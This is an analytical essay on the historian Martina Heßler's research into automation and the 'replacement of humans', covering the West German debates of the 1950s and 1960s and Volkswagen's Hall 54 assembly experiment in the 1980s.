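# Martina Heßler on automation and the "replacement of humans"

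## Heßler's question and the older debate about humans and machines

Martina Heßler (born 1968) is a German historian of technology. She studies the relation between people and machines, particularly what she calls the replacement of humans (*Ersetzung des Menschen*). This is the expectation, hopeful or fearful, that machines will take over what people do at work. Much of her research on it concerns West Germany between the 1950s and the 1980s, when engineers, trade unionists, journalists and philosophers argued about automation, a word that was new to most of them. They were worried or excited by the prospect of handing machines the control and steering of work as well as the physical effort.

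Heßler became a professor at the Offenbach college of design in 2006 and moved in 2010 to the Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, which belongs to the German armed forces. According to KIT's *Kurzbiografie Prof. Dr. Martina Heßler* (2019), a short biography for a lecture series in Karlsruhe, she has held the chair in the history of technology at the Technical University of Darmstadt since February 2019. TU Darmstadt lists her as head of its group in that field. Five of her works matter here:

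- Heßler (2014), *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung*, an article on Volkswagen's robot assembly hall in Wolfsburg.
- Heßler (2015), *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?*, an article on the West German automation debate of the 1950s and 1960s.
- Heßler (2015), *Herausforderungen der Automatisierung*, her introduction to the issue of the journal *Technikgeschichte* that contains the article.
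- *Zur Persistenz der Argumente im Automatisierungsdiskurs*, an essay on recurring arguments in the magazine issue *Arbeit und Digitalisierung* (2016).
- *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* (2025), a book on the picture of people as error-prone beside machines; a review appeared in the *Besprechungsteil* (2025) of *Technikgeschichte*.

### Method and sources

Heßler calls her approach a historical anthropology of technology. She asks how people in a given period understood the relation between humans and technology, who assigned humans which place in it, and whether people described themselves as distinct from machines or as merging with them. She declines to define "the human", whereas philosophical anthropology usually offers a theory of what human beings essentially are. The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen and the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, for example, both defined humans as technical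 beings. In Heßler's approach, Gehlen's definition, written in 1940, is a document for historians to explain in the context of its time rather than a premise. The handbook by Heßler and Liggieri (2020), *Technikanthropologie*, also starts without assuming an unchanging human nature.

In the seventeenth century, Descartes likened the human body to a machine but said that the mind made humans different. Reason was therefore the basis for what Heßler calls the special position of humans (*Sonderstellung*), the belief that people stand above machines. While a philosopher might ask whether Descartes was right, Heßler asks what became of this self-description three hundred years later, when West Germans began to read about the "electronic brain" (*Elektronengehirn*). Writers in the 1950s used this word for the computer, sometimes polemically, and especially when they discussed whether technology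 could replace human thinking.

In a 2019 interview for *Society – Technology – People*, a series by Germany's federal institute for vocational training (BIBB), Heßler explained why a historian of machines should care how people describe themselves. Engineers, she argued, always design for some picture of the person who will work with the machine, even if they never spell it out. Users also have a picture of themselves, for instance as the ones in control, and it affects which technology they accept and how they use it. She therefore counts such pictures among the conditions of technical development. She prefers "conditions" to "drivers" because "drivers" suggests a single responsible party. The claim is plausible, but Heßler does little to test it in her 2015 article, where she raises it in a footnote and does not follow any particular machine from an engineer's picture of the worker to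 a finished design.

In the same interview, she called it an illusion that humans remain the final decision-makers when machines decide in ways nobody can follow. This judgement about people and machines today goes further than her method strictly allows, because a history of what people once believed about them is not enough to support it.

Heßler chose work as her field of study because, in a society centred on work, a machine that takes over someone's work also affects that person's sense of who they are. Drawing on the historian Jürgen Kocka, she recounts how European writers from the Enlightenment on treated work as central to human self-realisation and dismissed leisure as empty time. By the twentieth century, paid work supplied income, social insurance, status and recognition, which is why historians speak of a work-centred society (*Arbeitsgesellschaft*).

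For the 2015 article, Heßler drew mainly on the journal of the Association of German Engineers (Verein Deutscher Ingenieure, VDI). She also used the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), the weekly *Die Zeit* and the trade unions' monthly, *Gewerkschaftliche Monatshefte*. Her sources included records of several conferences: two international meetings that the metalworkers' union IG Metall organised in the 1960s, a gathering of business representatives at the Protestant academy in Loccum, and a Frankfurt conference of the List Society. She also read widely cited books by the American automation advocate John Diebold, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the social scientists Helmut Schelsky, Friedrich Pollock and Georges Friedmann. She could not cover all the literature on automation, which one contributor was already calling a deluge in 1957.

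This mixture of sources affects what Heßler finds. She observes that engineers and the press discussed what humans are, while the unions wrote far more about wages, retraining and working hours. A historian who had started from union files would probably have found much less anthropology in the debate. Because the engineers also had a profession to defend, Heßler reads their articles as attempts to justify automation as well as to describe it.

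The article has further limits, most of which Heßler states herself. She covers only factories in West Germany. She leaves aside whether automation was profitable, whether it favoured monopolies, how it figured in the Cold War, and how East Germans discussed it. The United States appears as the place where the debate began and as the source of its examples, since West German factories offered few. Heßler opens her introduction with one such example. In 1956 a West German union volume published a piece by Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union, about a visit to Ford's model plant in Cleveland. Electrically controlled arms machined and checked the engine parts, and workers stood only at the junctions. Henry Ford II asked Reuther from whom he meant to collect union dues in future. Reuther, by his own account, asked in return to whom Ford meant to sell his cars. German readers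 learned a good deal about automation from stories like this, but Heßler did not research the American debate in as much depth as the West German one, and her findings apply to the West German side.

A perhaps more serious limitation is that Heßler studies what people said about automation, and most of these texts appeared before West German factories had much automatic equipment. She closes by noting that historians know little about how workers saw the change, and that nobody has written the history of those who lost their jobs to it.

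### What was new about automation

People in the 1950s did not agree on what "automation" meant. A writer in the union monthly remarked that there were as many opinions as people. Some authors saw nothing fundamentally new in it. Heßler reports that Diebold called the mill Oliver Evans built in 1784 an automatic factory and described the governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed, as the earliest automatic control device. Marx had already written of an automatic system of machinery. From the 1930s, and more often in the 1940s and 1950s, people spoke of "Detroit automation" in the American car industry, where manufacturers placed single-purpose machine tools in a row and used conveying equipment to pass the workpiece from one to the next.

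Heßler accepts these continuities but still dates a new phase to the second half of the twentieth century because of the attempt to transfer control and steering to machines. One example is the numerically controlled machine tool, which American machine-tool builders had in use from the late 1950s. On a hand-operated lathe or milling machine, a skilled worker guides the tool, watches the cut and corrects it. A numerically controlled machine carries out the individual steps of a stored program by itself. Motors had long supplied the force, and now the program also took over guiding the tool, which had been a good part of the worker's skill.

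The American historian David Noble, whose 1984 book Heßler counts among the classics of the field, interpreted these machines as a deliberate strategy to take power away from workers. He also found that the strategy did not work as intended. In the factories he studied, the machines stood idle more than average, and their reliability depended heavily on highly qualified operators and maintenance staff. Heßler sees clear traces of a politically inspired history in Noble's book, so the motive he ascribes to management calls for some caution, but his observation about downtime does not depend on that motive.

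An author in the union monthly wrote in 1956 that earlier mechanisation had replaced humans only as work animals, whereas automation replaced them as thinking beings. Heßler sees the 1950s as a break because the electronic brain seemed to threaten the ability to think, the one faculty that had guaranteed humans' special position since Descartes.

### Two older lines of argument

Heßler sketches earlier debates about machines in industry to show what the break was. She finds two lines of argument in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, though she concedes that they are hard to separate.

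One strand of the older debate concerns the outright replacement of workers. The machine breakers of early industrialisation attacked machines because they feared for their jobs. In the mid-nineteenth century, the arms manufacturer Samuel Colt claimed that machines could produce anything. Other American businessmen hoped to bring their workforce "down to zero", while some of their contemporaries insisted that machines had limits. Heßler credits Colt with starting a discussion that continues today. Colt, who was advertising a method of manufacture, shared the machine breakers' belief that machines could do without workers, but unlike them he welcomed the prospect.

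The other line concerns competition over particular skills, including which skills should pass from the worker to the machine and what happens to the worker afterwards. Marx gave the critical answer that dominated far into the twentieth century. He wrote that in the factory the worker serves the machine and becomes its living appendage, while the worker's virtuosity in handling the tool passes to the machine. Franz Reuleaux, a mechanical engineer who was not a socialist, saw this too, and in 1875 he noted a striking decline in workers' dexterity. He thought machines had become so self-acting that in places one could take them for rational beings, while the humans who served them sank to the level of machines. He called this a gruesome irony.

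Factory owners and engineers usually described the same transfer of skill as progress. Andrew Ure, an early champion of the factory system, wanted machine tools to replace workers, whom he considered prone to irregularities. Heßler identifies this contrast between the error-prone human and the superior machine as a commonplace throughout the history of the subject. Frederick Taylor's scientific management (1911) belongs to that history, although Taylor mechanised people rather than replacing them. He looked for the "one best way" to carry out each step of a job, so that managers could measure the work and write it on instruction cards, which workers then had to follow like living machines. A task written out in this way is much closer to one that a machine can perform, which may be why Heßler treats Taylor as part of a long effort to move knowledge out of workers' bodies and into machinery.

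Heßler's sketch is very cursory, as she says herself. She takes Colt from a modern history of American manufacturing and Ure from a quotation in Marx. The examples show that both lines of argument existed well before 1945, but not how many people held either view. Heßler says that a long-term study is still missing.

### Four meanings of "replacement"

The contrast between Colt and the machine breakers already suggests that "replacement" covers more than one idea. In her 2016 essay Heßler separates four.

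Engineers and managers often saw replacing humans as a way to remove a source of error. Heßler's main example is "Machines without Men", an article that Eric Leaver and John Brown published in the American magazine *Fortune* in 1946. They described a factory where flexible machines, with sensors better than any worker's sight, hearing and touch, would produce cheap goods without interruption. Such texts present humans as the weak component, too slow for the equipment.

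Replacement could also mean liberation from bad work. From the mid-1950s West German engineers and company representatives grew reluctant to praise the factory without people and emphasised what automation would spare workers. By the 1970s the phrase was "liberation from the cycle", meaning the tempo of the production line, and the promise extended to heavy, monotonous and dangerous jobs. But some workers did not want this. In 1964 *Der Spiegel* reported on "muscle men" who wanted to go home in a sweat-soaked shirt and had no desire to push buttons and levers. Hard labour had been a source of pride, and Heßler counts its disappearance as a loss for people like them.

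Unions and sociologists mostly had unemployment in mind. The best-known image of this fear is the *Der Spiegel* cover of 17 April 1978, which showed a small, helpless worker in the grip of a robot under the headline "Progress makes people jobless". Wiener had issued the same warning decades earlier, but it carried much more weight in West Germany after the oil crises and the recession than it had when there was nearly full employment.

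The last meaning is that humans become superfluous, and Heßler calls the fear of this anthropological. Wiener wrote of the "uncanny ability" of machines to imitate human behaviour, and in the 1950s many readers were appalled that machines might take over every human activity, including mental ones. Unemployment can be remedied by another job or at least eased by a pension, but neither helps much against the suspicion that humans are no longer needed for anything.

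The four meanings overlap, even in Heßler's own use of them. In 1954 an author named Kroh wrote in the VDI journal that one could in principle regard humans as replaceable by a technical device. Heßler's 2016 essay cites this sentence as an example of engineers wishing to get rid of humans as a source of error. Her 2015 article quotes more of the passage, in which Kroh concludes that the position of humans in the changed world is shaken.

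## West Germany in the 1950s and 1960s: from replacing workers to making them masters

Kroh's sentence about replaceable humans belonged to a debate whose terms came largely from North America. One of its most quoted texts was Leaver and Brown's "Machines without Men". Leaver, an inventor of instruments, and Brown, a physicist and writer, were both about thirty and had worked on radar in Canada during the war. Noble describes their design in *Forces of Production*. Sensors, punched cards, magnetised tape and a computer would collect and process information. Control units would turn the results into commands for motors, check what the motors did and correct any difference. Conveyors, machine tools and "hand-arm machines", which we would call robots, would do the manufacturing. Once the computer had a sheet listing the operations for a part, the part would go through machining, inspection,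 assembly and packing without anyone touching it, and the only staff left would be managers, engineers and technicians.

Leaver and Brown called the human machine tender "at best a makeshift". They said their devices would never demand higher wages, a pointed remark in 1946, a year of American strikes. But they expected resistance and answered it in the same article. They wrote that the automatic controls of their day were degrading the worker to "an unskilled and tradeless nonentity", and that the fully automatic factory would reverse this by moving production workers up into technicians' jobs. They admitted that waves of temporary unemployment might occur and suggested retraining and a two- or three-day working week. Heßler leaves out this half of the article, although it contains much the same promise that she assigns to a later phase of the West German debate.

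Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), began from the same technology and was far gloomier. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he thought the automatic factory could be built with the sort of effort that had gone into wartime radar. He argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on pay low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Computers would devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might keep their value, as skilled carpenters had, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy. Wiener took this warning to officials of the CIO, an American union federation. They listened sympathetically, but he and they agreed that union leaders knew how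 to handle disputes over wages and conditions and were quite unprepared for a question this large.

German unions often cited Wiener, while engineers preferred Diebold's *Automation, the advent of the automatic factory* (1952), which came out in German in 1954. Diebold wrote that humans were generally rather poorly constructed for industrial tasks. He also predicted that automation would bring back the pride of the craftsman and real joy in work. In the United States, Time's *Come the Revolution* reported an implausibly precise estimate by a man named Gulick that intelligent machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than a hundred employees, and that about 7.5 million workers would lose their jobs to them within ten years.

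### The factory without people

Contributors to the VDI journal compared people with machines with little embarrassment, writing that machines were faster, steadier and more precise, did not tire and produced less scrap. In 1956 Anton Steeger, who wrote several of the articles that Heßler quotes, observed that human reactions often could not keep up with the speed of the machines, which made removing the worker the obvious remedy.

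W. Hoffmeister wrote in the same year that full automation should relieve people of both carrying out and steering the processes in a factory. The same pages of the journal describe an ideal plant that would start when somebody pushed a button and run at the highest efficiency, with no human help, until somebody pushed another. Having people inspect the products violated this principle, so engineers should aim to automate inspection too. In 1967, the *Brockhaus* encyclopaedia's first entry on automation still gave the limits of human performance as a main reason for it. The editors dropped the sentence from the next edition.

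Heßler connects this confidence with cybernetics. Suppose a worker watches a gauge and closes a valve when the needle passes a mark. In cybernetic terms, the worker takes in information, compares it with a target and sends out a command. Once an engineer can express those steps in numbers, the process works the same whether a person or an apparatus performs them. Siegfried Balke, the federal minister for atomic affairs, wrote in 1957 that an apparatus could replace the person who draws a conclusion from a measurement. The cyberneticist Abraham Moles went further and thought it did not matter whether the elements of a system were people or devices.

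Many readers found the prospect of machines replacing human thought more disturbing than a faster loom or a stronger press. A writer in the union monthly observed that people had so far believed themselves irreplaceable as thinkers. Reuther wrote that mechanical judgement was replacing human judgement and that engineers could make it infallible. Balke spoke of a "transcendental" fright. At the List Society's conference in 1960, the former Reich chancellor Hans Luther recalled the dinosaurs' enormous bodies and tiny heads and asked whether humans might perish in the same way if their own heads became unnaturally small. The philosopher Günther Anders had already described in 1956 the shame people felt before machines that could do so much more than they could.

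Journalists and popular authors did much to spread the fear, and grand language persisted in print well after the engineers had become more cautious. Baranowsky's *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)*, an article from the early 1960s that a political monthly reprinted in 2023, still presents cybernetics as the guiding spirit of "factories without people". Baranowsky also described planning machines that ran through ten thousand variants of a crisis to find the best foreign policy.

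### The promise of mastery

From about the middle of the 1950s, engineers talked less about replacing workers and more about making them masters of the machines. Balke assured readers in 1957 that nobody would be able to build the "dream factory" that ran entirely without human intervention, and that people would remain masters of the tools they had made. He thought that being master of a fully automated plant gave real satisfaction. Steeger conceded that workers had sometimes looked like slaves of the machine who merely operated levers, but he promised that automation would make them rulers of the machine again. He considered the worker's new independence as a controller the best result of automation. Another contributor to the journal called the worker a "creator", and some engineers even imagined workers in dinner jackets.

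The sociologist Helmut Schelsky gave the idea academic backing. He expected automation to make industrial work more human by freeing workers from the tempo of the machines and so from the constraints of Taylor's system. Some union authors agreed. As early as 1953, Erik Nölting wrote in the union monthly that the "worker-engineer" would succeed the dull factory drudge. Marx had complained that the worker was becoming an appendage of the machine, and in effect all these writers expected automation to reverse this by putting the worker in command.

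All this depended on the claim that automation would take over only routine work, mental as well as physical. If so, factories would need highly trained people to supervise what was left. The electronic brain would not threaten human reason, and workers would have to use their reason on the job, which they had not had to do before.

Heßler finds three older or wider currents of thought behind this picture of the worker. Readers knew the master and servant from Luke's Gospel and from Hegel, whose chapter on them had deeply impressed the young Marx. In Hegel's version the master comes to depend on the servant's labour, but the engineers left this dependence out and simply called electronics a tireless slave. They could also appeal to the special position of humans, which they based on creative power as well as reason.

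Heßler's explanation rests mostly on the remaining influence, the criticism of technology in the years after the war. After mechanised warfare, industrialised killing and the atomic bomb, many West Germans thought of technology as a "demon" that had escaped human control. Contributors to the VDI journal repeatedly wrote that technology stood accused, and engineers felt accused along with it. In 1950 one of them called for the restoration of the West's badly shaken image of humanity, and another declared engineers the representatives of a new humanism. Heßler argues that automation gave engineers a way to respond. A worker who directs the machine from a control desk, free of its rhythm, does not look like a victim of technology, so this image could justify their profession as well as automation itself. She concludes that they could no longer say openly that machines would replace humans in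 steering and control.

Here the engineers disagreed with the cyberneticists, who were looking for what people and machines had in common. The engineers had used the cybernetic account of work to show that machines could take over a task, but would not accept that it described the person who did the task. Balke, at least, was aware that talk of people's central place had become a ritual. He remarked in 1957 that, by an unwritten law, speakers on festive occasions had to bow to the human spirit and assure everyone that people, of course, stood at the centre.

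### Boredom at the control desk

Other observers thought the worker at the control desk had very little to do. Union authors wrote about monotony, isolation and nervous strain. The worker might sit idle for long stretches but could not relax, because a fault could occur at any moment and require quick action. Luther, borrowing from Friedmann, described this as underemployment that demanded extreme concentration. *Der Spiegel* reported that enforced idleness gave workers guilt complexes and a senseless urge to keep busy, and that some firms allowed table tennis or let their staff breed fish in private aquariums. Anders called it a new kind of unemployment that coincided with having a job.

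They also disagreed with the engineers about what the old work had meant. At the 1960 conference the sociologist Hans Popitz said that automation put the relation between physical and other work in a new light, and that one could already see what the absence of heavy physical labour would probably mean for an industrial society. Anders summed up the manual worker's outlook as "I sweat, therefore I am". He published this line, and the one about unemployment at work, only in 1980, so they are better evidence for his own interpretation than for what people were saying in the 1950s. But workers quoted in *Die Zeit* in 1964 had already said something similar, that automated work was no work at all.

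Skilled workers were not safe from this either. *Der Spiegel* wrote that the diligent craftsman who loved his material made a poor automation worker. In 1960 a contributor to the VDI journal called for a new type of worker who was quick to grasp things, adaptable and not "ponderous". This is hard to reconcile with Diebold's prediction of a new craftsman's pride.

Günter Friedrichs, an automation specialist at IG Metall, was sarcastic about the promise of creative work. He wrote that there was some truth in it in the long run, but that in the long run, as Keynes knew, we are all dead. He expected some workers to move up and others down, and Heßler notes that the first studies by industrial sociologists confirmed this. Friedmann had said in 1960 that the available studies showed no clear trend, since automation upgraded some jobs only slightly and lowered the skill needed for others.

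Friedrichs (1967), in *Der arbeitende Mensch im Zugriff der Kybernetik*, reported that in 1950 West German industry needed 203 hours of workers' time to produce goods worth 1,000 marks. By 1966 it needed 78 hours for the same quantity. He credited automation together with other modern technology, so the figures do not measure the effect of automation alone. Friedrichs (1962), in *Technischer Fortschritt und Beschäftigung*, had listed some of the other causes, including new forms of organisation, ordinary mechanisation, plastics and office machines.

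Yet the unions wanted a say in how firms introduced automation rather than opposing it, a position that was easier to take in a boom. West Germany reached full employment in 1961, and real wages were rising. As early as 1958, a writer in *Die Zeit* had found a kind of "lethargic calm" about automation among the public. The union leader Ludwig Rosenberg warned in 1963 that full employment was temporarily hiding automation's effects. In the United States, by contrast, Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* at about this time that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

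There was also not much automation in West Germany to oppose. In 1957 a contributor to the union monthly complained that the debate lacked concrete facts and rested on hypotheses with little practical experience behind them. Heßler dates the wider use of industrial robots to the 1970s, when the microprocessor also made it possible to automate much more of the programming and control of production. She compares the earlier debate to what people now call technology assessment, an attempt to work out the consequences of a technology in advance, and rejects the view that it was merely visionary. The comparison seems fair to the unions, who had definite demands, but it is generous to the passages about creators and dinner jackets.

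American oil refineries suggest what the controller's job could be like. Texaco put its Port Arthur refinery under digital computer control in 1959. In the early installations, according to Noble, the computer printed out recommendations and the operators adjusted the plant themselves, which sounds close to what the German engineers had in mind. But under the scheme described in a trade journal, any change an operator made had to pass "reasonableness tests" that supervisors had stored in the computer. The operators found that with close attention they could do as well as the computer, though not continuously and not without stress and fatigue. The number of production workers in American refining fell from 112,500 in 1957 to 81,900 in 1964. The workers who stayed could thus become controllers, though closely supervised ones, while many others lost their jobs. Refineries run continuous processes,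 which are easier to automate than car assembly, so these figures are no guide to factories in general.

### Did the engineers change their argument because they felt accused?

Heßler presents the engineers' two positions as a sequence, with early enthusiasm for replacement giving way to reassurance. Her footnotes suggest that the two overlapped. Kroh thought in 1954 that humans were replaceable in principle, but in the same article he called for people to become conscious of their special position. Steeger complained about slow human reactions and promised the worker mastery in a single article of 1956, and a year later he still defined the aim of automation as running as many operations as possible without people. Balke's article of 1957 also contains both arguments. Heßler does not count articles by year, so it is hard to tell how far the balance shifted. She may well be right that talk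 of the error-prone human became less aggressive in the late 1950s and the 1960s, but "reversal" is probably too strong a word for this change.

An engineer can hold both positions, wanting to remove ninety machine tenders and believing that the ten people who remain will have better jobs. Leaver and Brown had argued roughly this in 1946. The change in the VDI journal may mainly have been in which of these groups the engineers preferred to write about.

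Another explanation is technical experience. At the 1960 conference Clodwig Kapferer said that the picture of automation had changed fundamentally in recent years, from full automation to "small automation". Heßler mentions this remark in a footnote without pursuing it, but it deserves more weight. If engineers had learned that automatic equipment needed skilled people to set it up, watch it and repair it, they had reason to write about such people whether or not anyone was accusing them of anything. Balke's statement about the dream factory can be read as comfort for the public, but it was also a technical forecast, and it was correct for the factories of his time. Heßler leaves some room for this explanation, since she says only that the excited public debate was "presumably also" a reason why authors toned down the vision of the empty factory. Realism explains why engineers expected people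 to stay in the factory, but not why they called them rulers and creators, which Heßler's account explains better.

Heßler does not compare West Germany with the United States, but the comparison points to a further difficulty. In *The Brain Builders*, a 1950s Time story about IBM, the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., hoped to mechanise the drab, repetitive thinking of everyday business, and the magazine expected this to free people for "creative thought". Time judged that total automation was still a long step away, and in the same passage promised "new dignity for the laboring man". American employers had unions to calm as well. *Calling All Jobs* (1954), a National Association of Manufacturers pamphlet on automatic machines, framed the question as "Frankenstein or Eli Whitney" (Whitney was the American inventor of the cotton gin) and answered with a promise of more jobs.

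The promise of better and more creative work therefore did not depend on having lost a war. People who sold or installed automatic machines had a motive to make it in either country, and the German engineers could have taken it straight from Diebold. The atomic bomb troubled Americans too. Wiener wrote that he and his colleagues were handing their science to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". The war seems to explain the particular language of the VDI journal, with its shaken image of humanity and its new humanism, better than it explains the promise itself. Heßler worked from what the engineers published. To separate their motives, historians would need letters, minutes or company files in which the engineers discussed what to tell the public.

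Published texts are even weaker evidence about the workers. Two surveys from the period might help. Otto Neuloh and Herbert Wiedemann studied how metalworkers in North Rhine-Westphalia reacted to new technology, and Günther Benad and Helmut Paul reported on public opinion about automation. Heßler cites both but does not say what they found. She recalls a 1962 cartoon in *Der Spiegel* in which workers brawl over who gets to press a button, and comments that this does not seem to have happened. She guesses that workers who kept their jobs were less unhappy than the press and the unions suggested, but probably did not feel like masters or creators.

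## Volkswagen's Hall 54: an attempt to automate car assembly in the 1980s

West Germans argued about automatic factories in the 1950s, when hardly any existed. In 1983 Volkswagen opened one, Hall 54, at its main plant in Wolfsburg. Machines there took over part of the final assembly of the Golf, the stage at which workers fit the engine, tank, brake lines and many other parts into a painted body. *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (Heßler 2014) compares what people said about replacing workers with what happened when Volkswagen tried it.

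### Volkswagen's reasons

Volkswagen had recovered from the crisis of the mid-1970s, but it could not supply enough Golfs in many markets, which it blamed on strikes and pay disputes. It also complained about rising wages and the strong D-mark. A Volkswagen delegation visited Japan at the start of the 1980s, and the staff magazine, *Autogramm*, reported that the country used robots on a massive scale and did not demonise technology. Siegfried Höhn, who headed financial and investment planning in Wolfsburg, said in 1981 that automation had made Japanese production so much more economical that Volkswagen had to try to catch up. In its annual report for 1983, Volkswagen said there was no alternative to automation.

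Other carmakers were changing assembly in different ways. Jürgens (2023), in *Automatisierung und Arbeit in der Automobilindustrie*, describes Volvo's plan for a plant where small teams would build stationary cars, and Opel's separate work islands for doors and cockpits. Volkswagen's planners expected automation to save labour and to give the remaining workers more room, because at some stations four or more workers had been getting in each other's way.

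Heßler finds Volkswagen's public defence strikingly similar to the arguments of the 1950s. *Autogramm* told its readers that "Robby does the dirty work", that there would be no "ghost halls", and that programming, controlling and analysing would still require human intelligence. This repeated the old promise that workers would be masters at the control desk, but this time some rules supported it. According to Jürgens, the planning papers for every robot project had to state its expected effects on working conditions as well as costs. Management had also agreed with the union and the works council to give job security the same weight as profit in decisions about new technology.

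Newspapers announced that "Robby is coming" and that robots were replacing the fitter. IG Metall's members' magazine wrote of the employers' dream of a factory without people. Siegfried Ehlers, who chaired the works council, said in 1983 that the conversion would eliminate 1,020 jobs in Wolfsburg before the summer shutdown.

### What the machines did

The engineers began by redesigning the car. On the old Golf, workers had to bend into a cramped engine bay. The front of the new body stayed open until the engine was installed, and then a separate front-end module closed it. Volkswagen accepted that this would delay the new model by a year, which Jürgens considers unusual.

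A scanner read each body's identification plate, and a mainframe computer looked up the parts for that car. On lines in the basement, machines joined the engine to the gearbox and put on the right drive belt. A lift carried the finished unit up to the main line, where machines moved it into the body's open front and bolted it in place. Further along, they bent and fitted brake lines, pushed fuel lines into the tunnel under the car, attached the exhaust, battery and tank, laid in the spare wheel and closed the tailgate. Each station on the automated main line had 11 to 25 seconds to do its work.

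At the start of the 1980s, carmakers worldwide had automated on average less than 5 per cent of final assembly. Hall 54 reached 25 per cent, and Volkswagen saw this as only a beginning. Many people came to see the hall, including the king and queen of Spain.

About 4,000 people now did work that had previously occupied 5,000. Among them were 85 system operators, who diagnosed faults after eighteen months of training, and 130 maintenance workers, who serviced and repaired the robots. Another 60 people fed parts into the machines, very simple work that the works council criticised. Unlike these feeders, the operators came fairly close to the controllers that engineers had promised in the 1950s.

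An internal assessment that Jürgens quotes put the saving at about three hours of labour per car, two from automation itself and one from better conditions at the manual stations. But sales rose and the cars became more elaborate, so Volkswagen's overall need for staff still grew strongly, and the company missed its productivity target.

### The badly threaded screw

Volkswagen expected few faults. *Autogramm* wrote in 1984 that a system so precise should also work without errors and monitor itself. Heßler's best example of what went wrong is a screw whose thread did not meet the specification.

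A fitter who picks up a faulty screw will probably notice and take another. The robot could not reject it and drove it in. Sensors then checked whether the screw had reached the right torque and angle. If either value was outside the permitted range, a red lamp lit up, the line stopped, and a screen showed the operator which car needed attention. A person then had to work out what had gone wrong and fix it.

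The same thing happened with larger parts. One of the engineers responsible admitted in 1983 that the robots worked only if everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre. Parts from the press shop and the body shop often did not, and the lines stopped repeatedly. Production engineers began to call the place "Hölle 54" (Hell 54).

In the year the hall opened, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on why automation can make human operators more important. It describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient and therefore tries to eliminate them. But the designer makes errors too, and operators still have to do whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching, because nobody can keep their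 attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. They also become worse at taking over, because skills fade without practice and taking over calls for more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely require anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Heßler adds that Hall 54 needed people mainly to correct the robots' errors. This adds less than she suggests, since Bainbridge's operator also steps in when the automatic equipment fails, though less often. Bainbridge was thinking of process plants and aircraft, where the operator may wait a long time for something to happen, and she noted that frequent alarms would give operators plenty of experience. Alarms were frequent in Hall 54. Heßler's point matters more for her own subject, because managers had justified automation by citing human error,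 and now humans were correcting the machines. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that training, procedures and design treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of them would work without it.

### Were the robots to blame?

Jürgens thinks that too many accounts, Heßler's among them, blame the robots. The automated lines had only 46 robots, about 2.5 per cent of the mechanisation effort. Most of the equipment was transfer machinery, which moves a workpiece through a fixed series of stations. Jürgens interviewed people at the plant in December 1989, and the head of planning told him that the robots had started working fairly quickly. Production control had caused much worse trouble. If the cars got out of sequence, workers had to walk along the rows and sort the parts by hand. Sensors counted passing safety shoes as parts, a trembling conveyor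 made a counter keep counting, and barcode readers misread labels. When workers put fallen parts back on the belt, the parts ended up in the wrong cars.

Jürgens seems to be right about the robots. A head of planning has some interest in defending the equipment, but the number of robots comes from other sources. Jürgens also had access to internal files, while Heßler had to rely mostly on published material because Volkswagen keeps its files closed for thirty years. Heßler's argument still holds if "robots" is replaced with "machines", since people had to clear up the control faults as well, and she traces many stoppages to inaccurate parts from other departments.

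A technical employee described to Jürgens what workers did in a serious breakdown. They opened the safety fence, took the part off the conveyor and shut the fence again. They fitted the part by hand at an empty station inside the line, then opened the fence again, quickly tightened the bolts and got out. The planners had provided no reserve staff for this, so foremen had to pull people from other areas and often instruct them one by one. A works councillor said that workers who moved to the hall later received hardly any training, although the programmable controls were unlike anything they knew from the body shop. This seems inconsistent with the eighteen months of training for the first operators, and Bainbridge had warned about this problem. Data from the company's health insurance fund showed above-average sick leave in the automated areas.

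After some difficult years, Hall 54's equipment was available 92 per cent of the time, more than the 80 per cent the planners had assumed.

### A limit of knowledge

Heßler explains the failures by distinguishing between kinds of knowledge. Turning a worker's task into rules for a computer worked well for welding, where the robot repeats the same movement. Final assembly evidently required another kind of knowledge as well.

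In the 1980s many sociologists called the missing element tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had developed the idea in the 1950s in opposition to cybernetics. He observed that people know more than they can say, and concluded that nobody could ever spell out all human knowledge and transfer it to a program. Heßler credits him with identifying something engineers had underestimated, but finds his description vague.

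In 2010, the sociologist Harry Collins tried to make the term less mysterious by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. Some knowledge is tacit only because people keep it secret. Bodily knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard to put into rules, though possible in principle. Collective knowledge consists of largely unwritten social rules, which people can learn only by growing up or living among those who follow them.

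The example of the screw does not fit any of these categories very well. Nobody was keeping a secret, and rejecting a bad screw takes more than a practised movement but hardly requires knowledge of social rules. Heßler therefore replaces Collins's collective knowledge with an experience-based ability to decide (*erfahrungsbasierte Entscheidungsfähigkeit*). People with this ability can judge whether a screw is usable, work out why something has gone wrong and choose what to do next. The robots in Hall 54 ran fixed algorithms that did not connect recognising a fault with acting on it.

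Heßler says only that the robots of that time lacked this ability, which puts her closer to Collins than to Polanyi. If machines can gather experience, they may one day acquire an ability that depends on it. In 1984, *Autogramm* speculated that a machine able to observe and react to its surroundings might exist in twenty years.

Her explanation works better for the screw than for the hall as a whole. Jürgens doubts that more computing power would have solved the problem of faulty parts, and thinks that workers on the spot could hardly have coped with it either. He considers the growth in product variants the central problem of Hall 54. The machinery was not flexible enough for the four-wheel-drive Golf, which Volkswagen introduced in 1986/87 and which had many additional parts. The company kept the standard drive units on the line and moved those that took more work to separate bays, where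 two workers assembled each one. Experienced judgement might have helped with the growth in variants, but offering fewer options would have helped too.

### Human skill returns to favour

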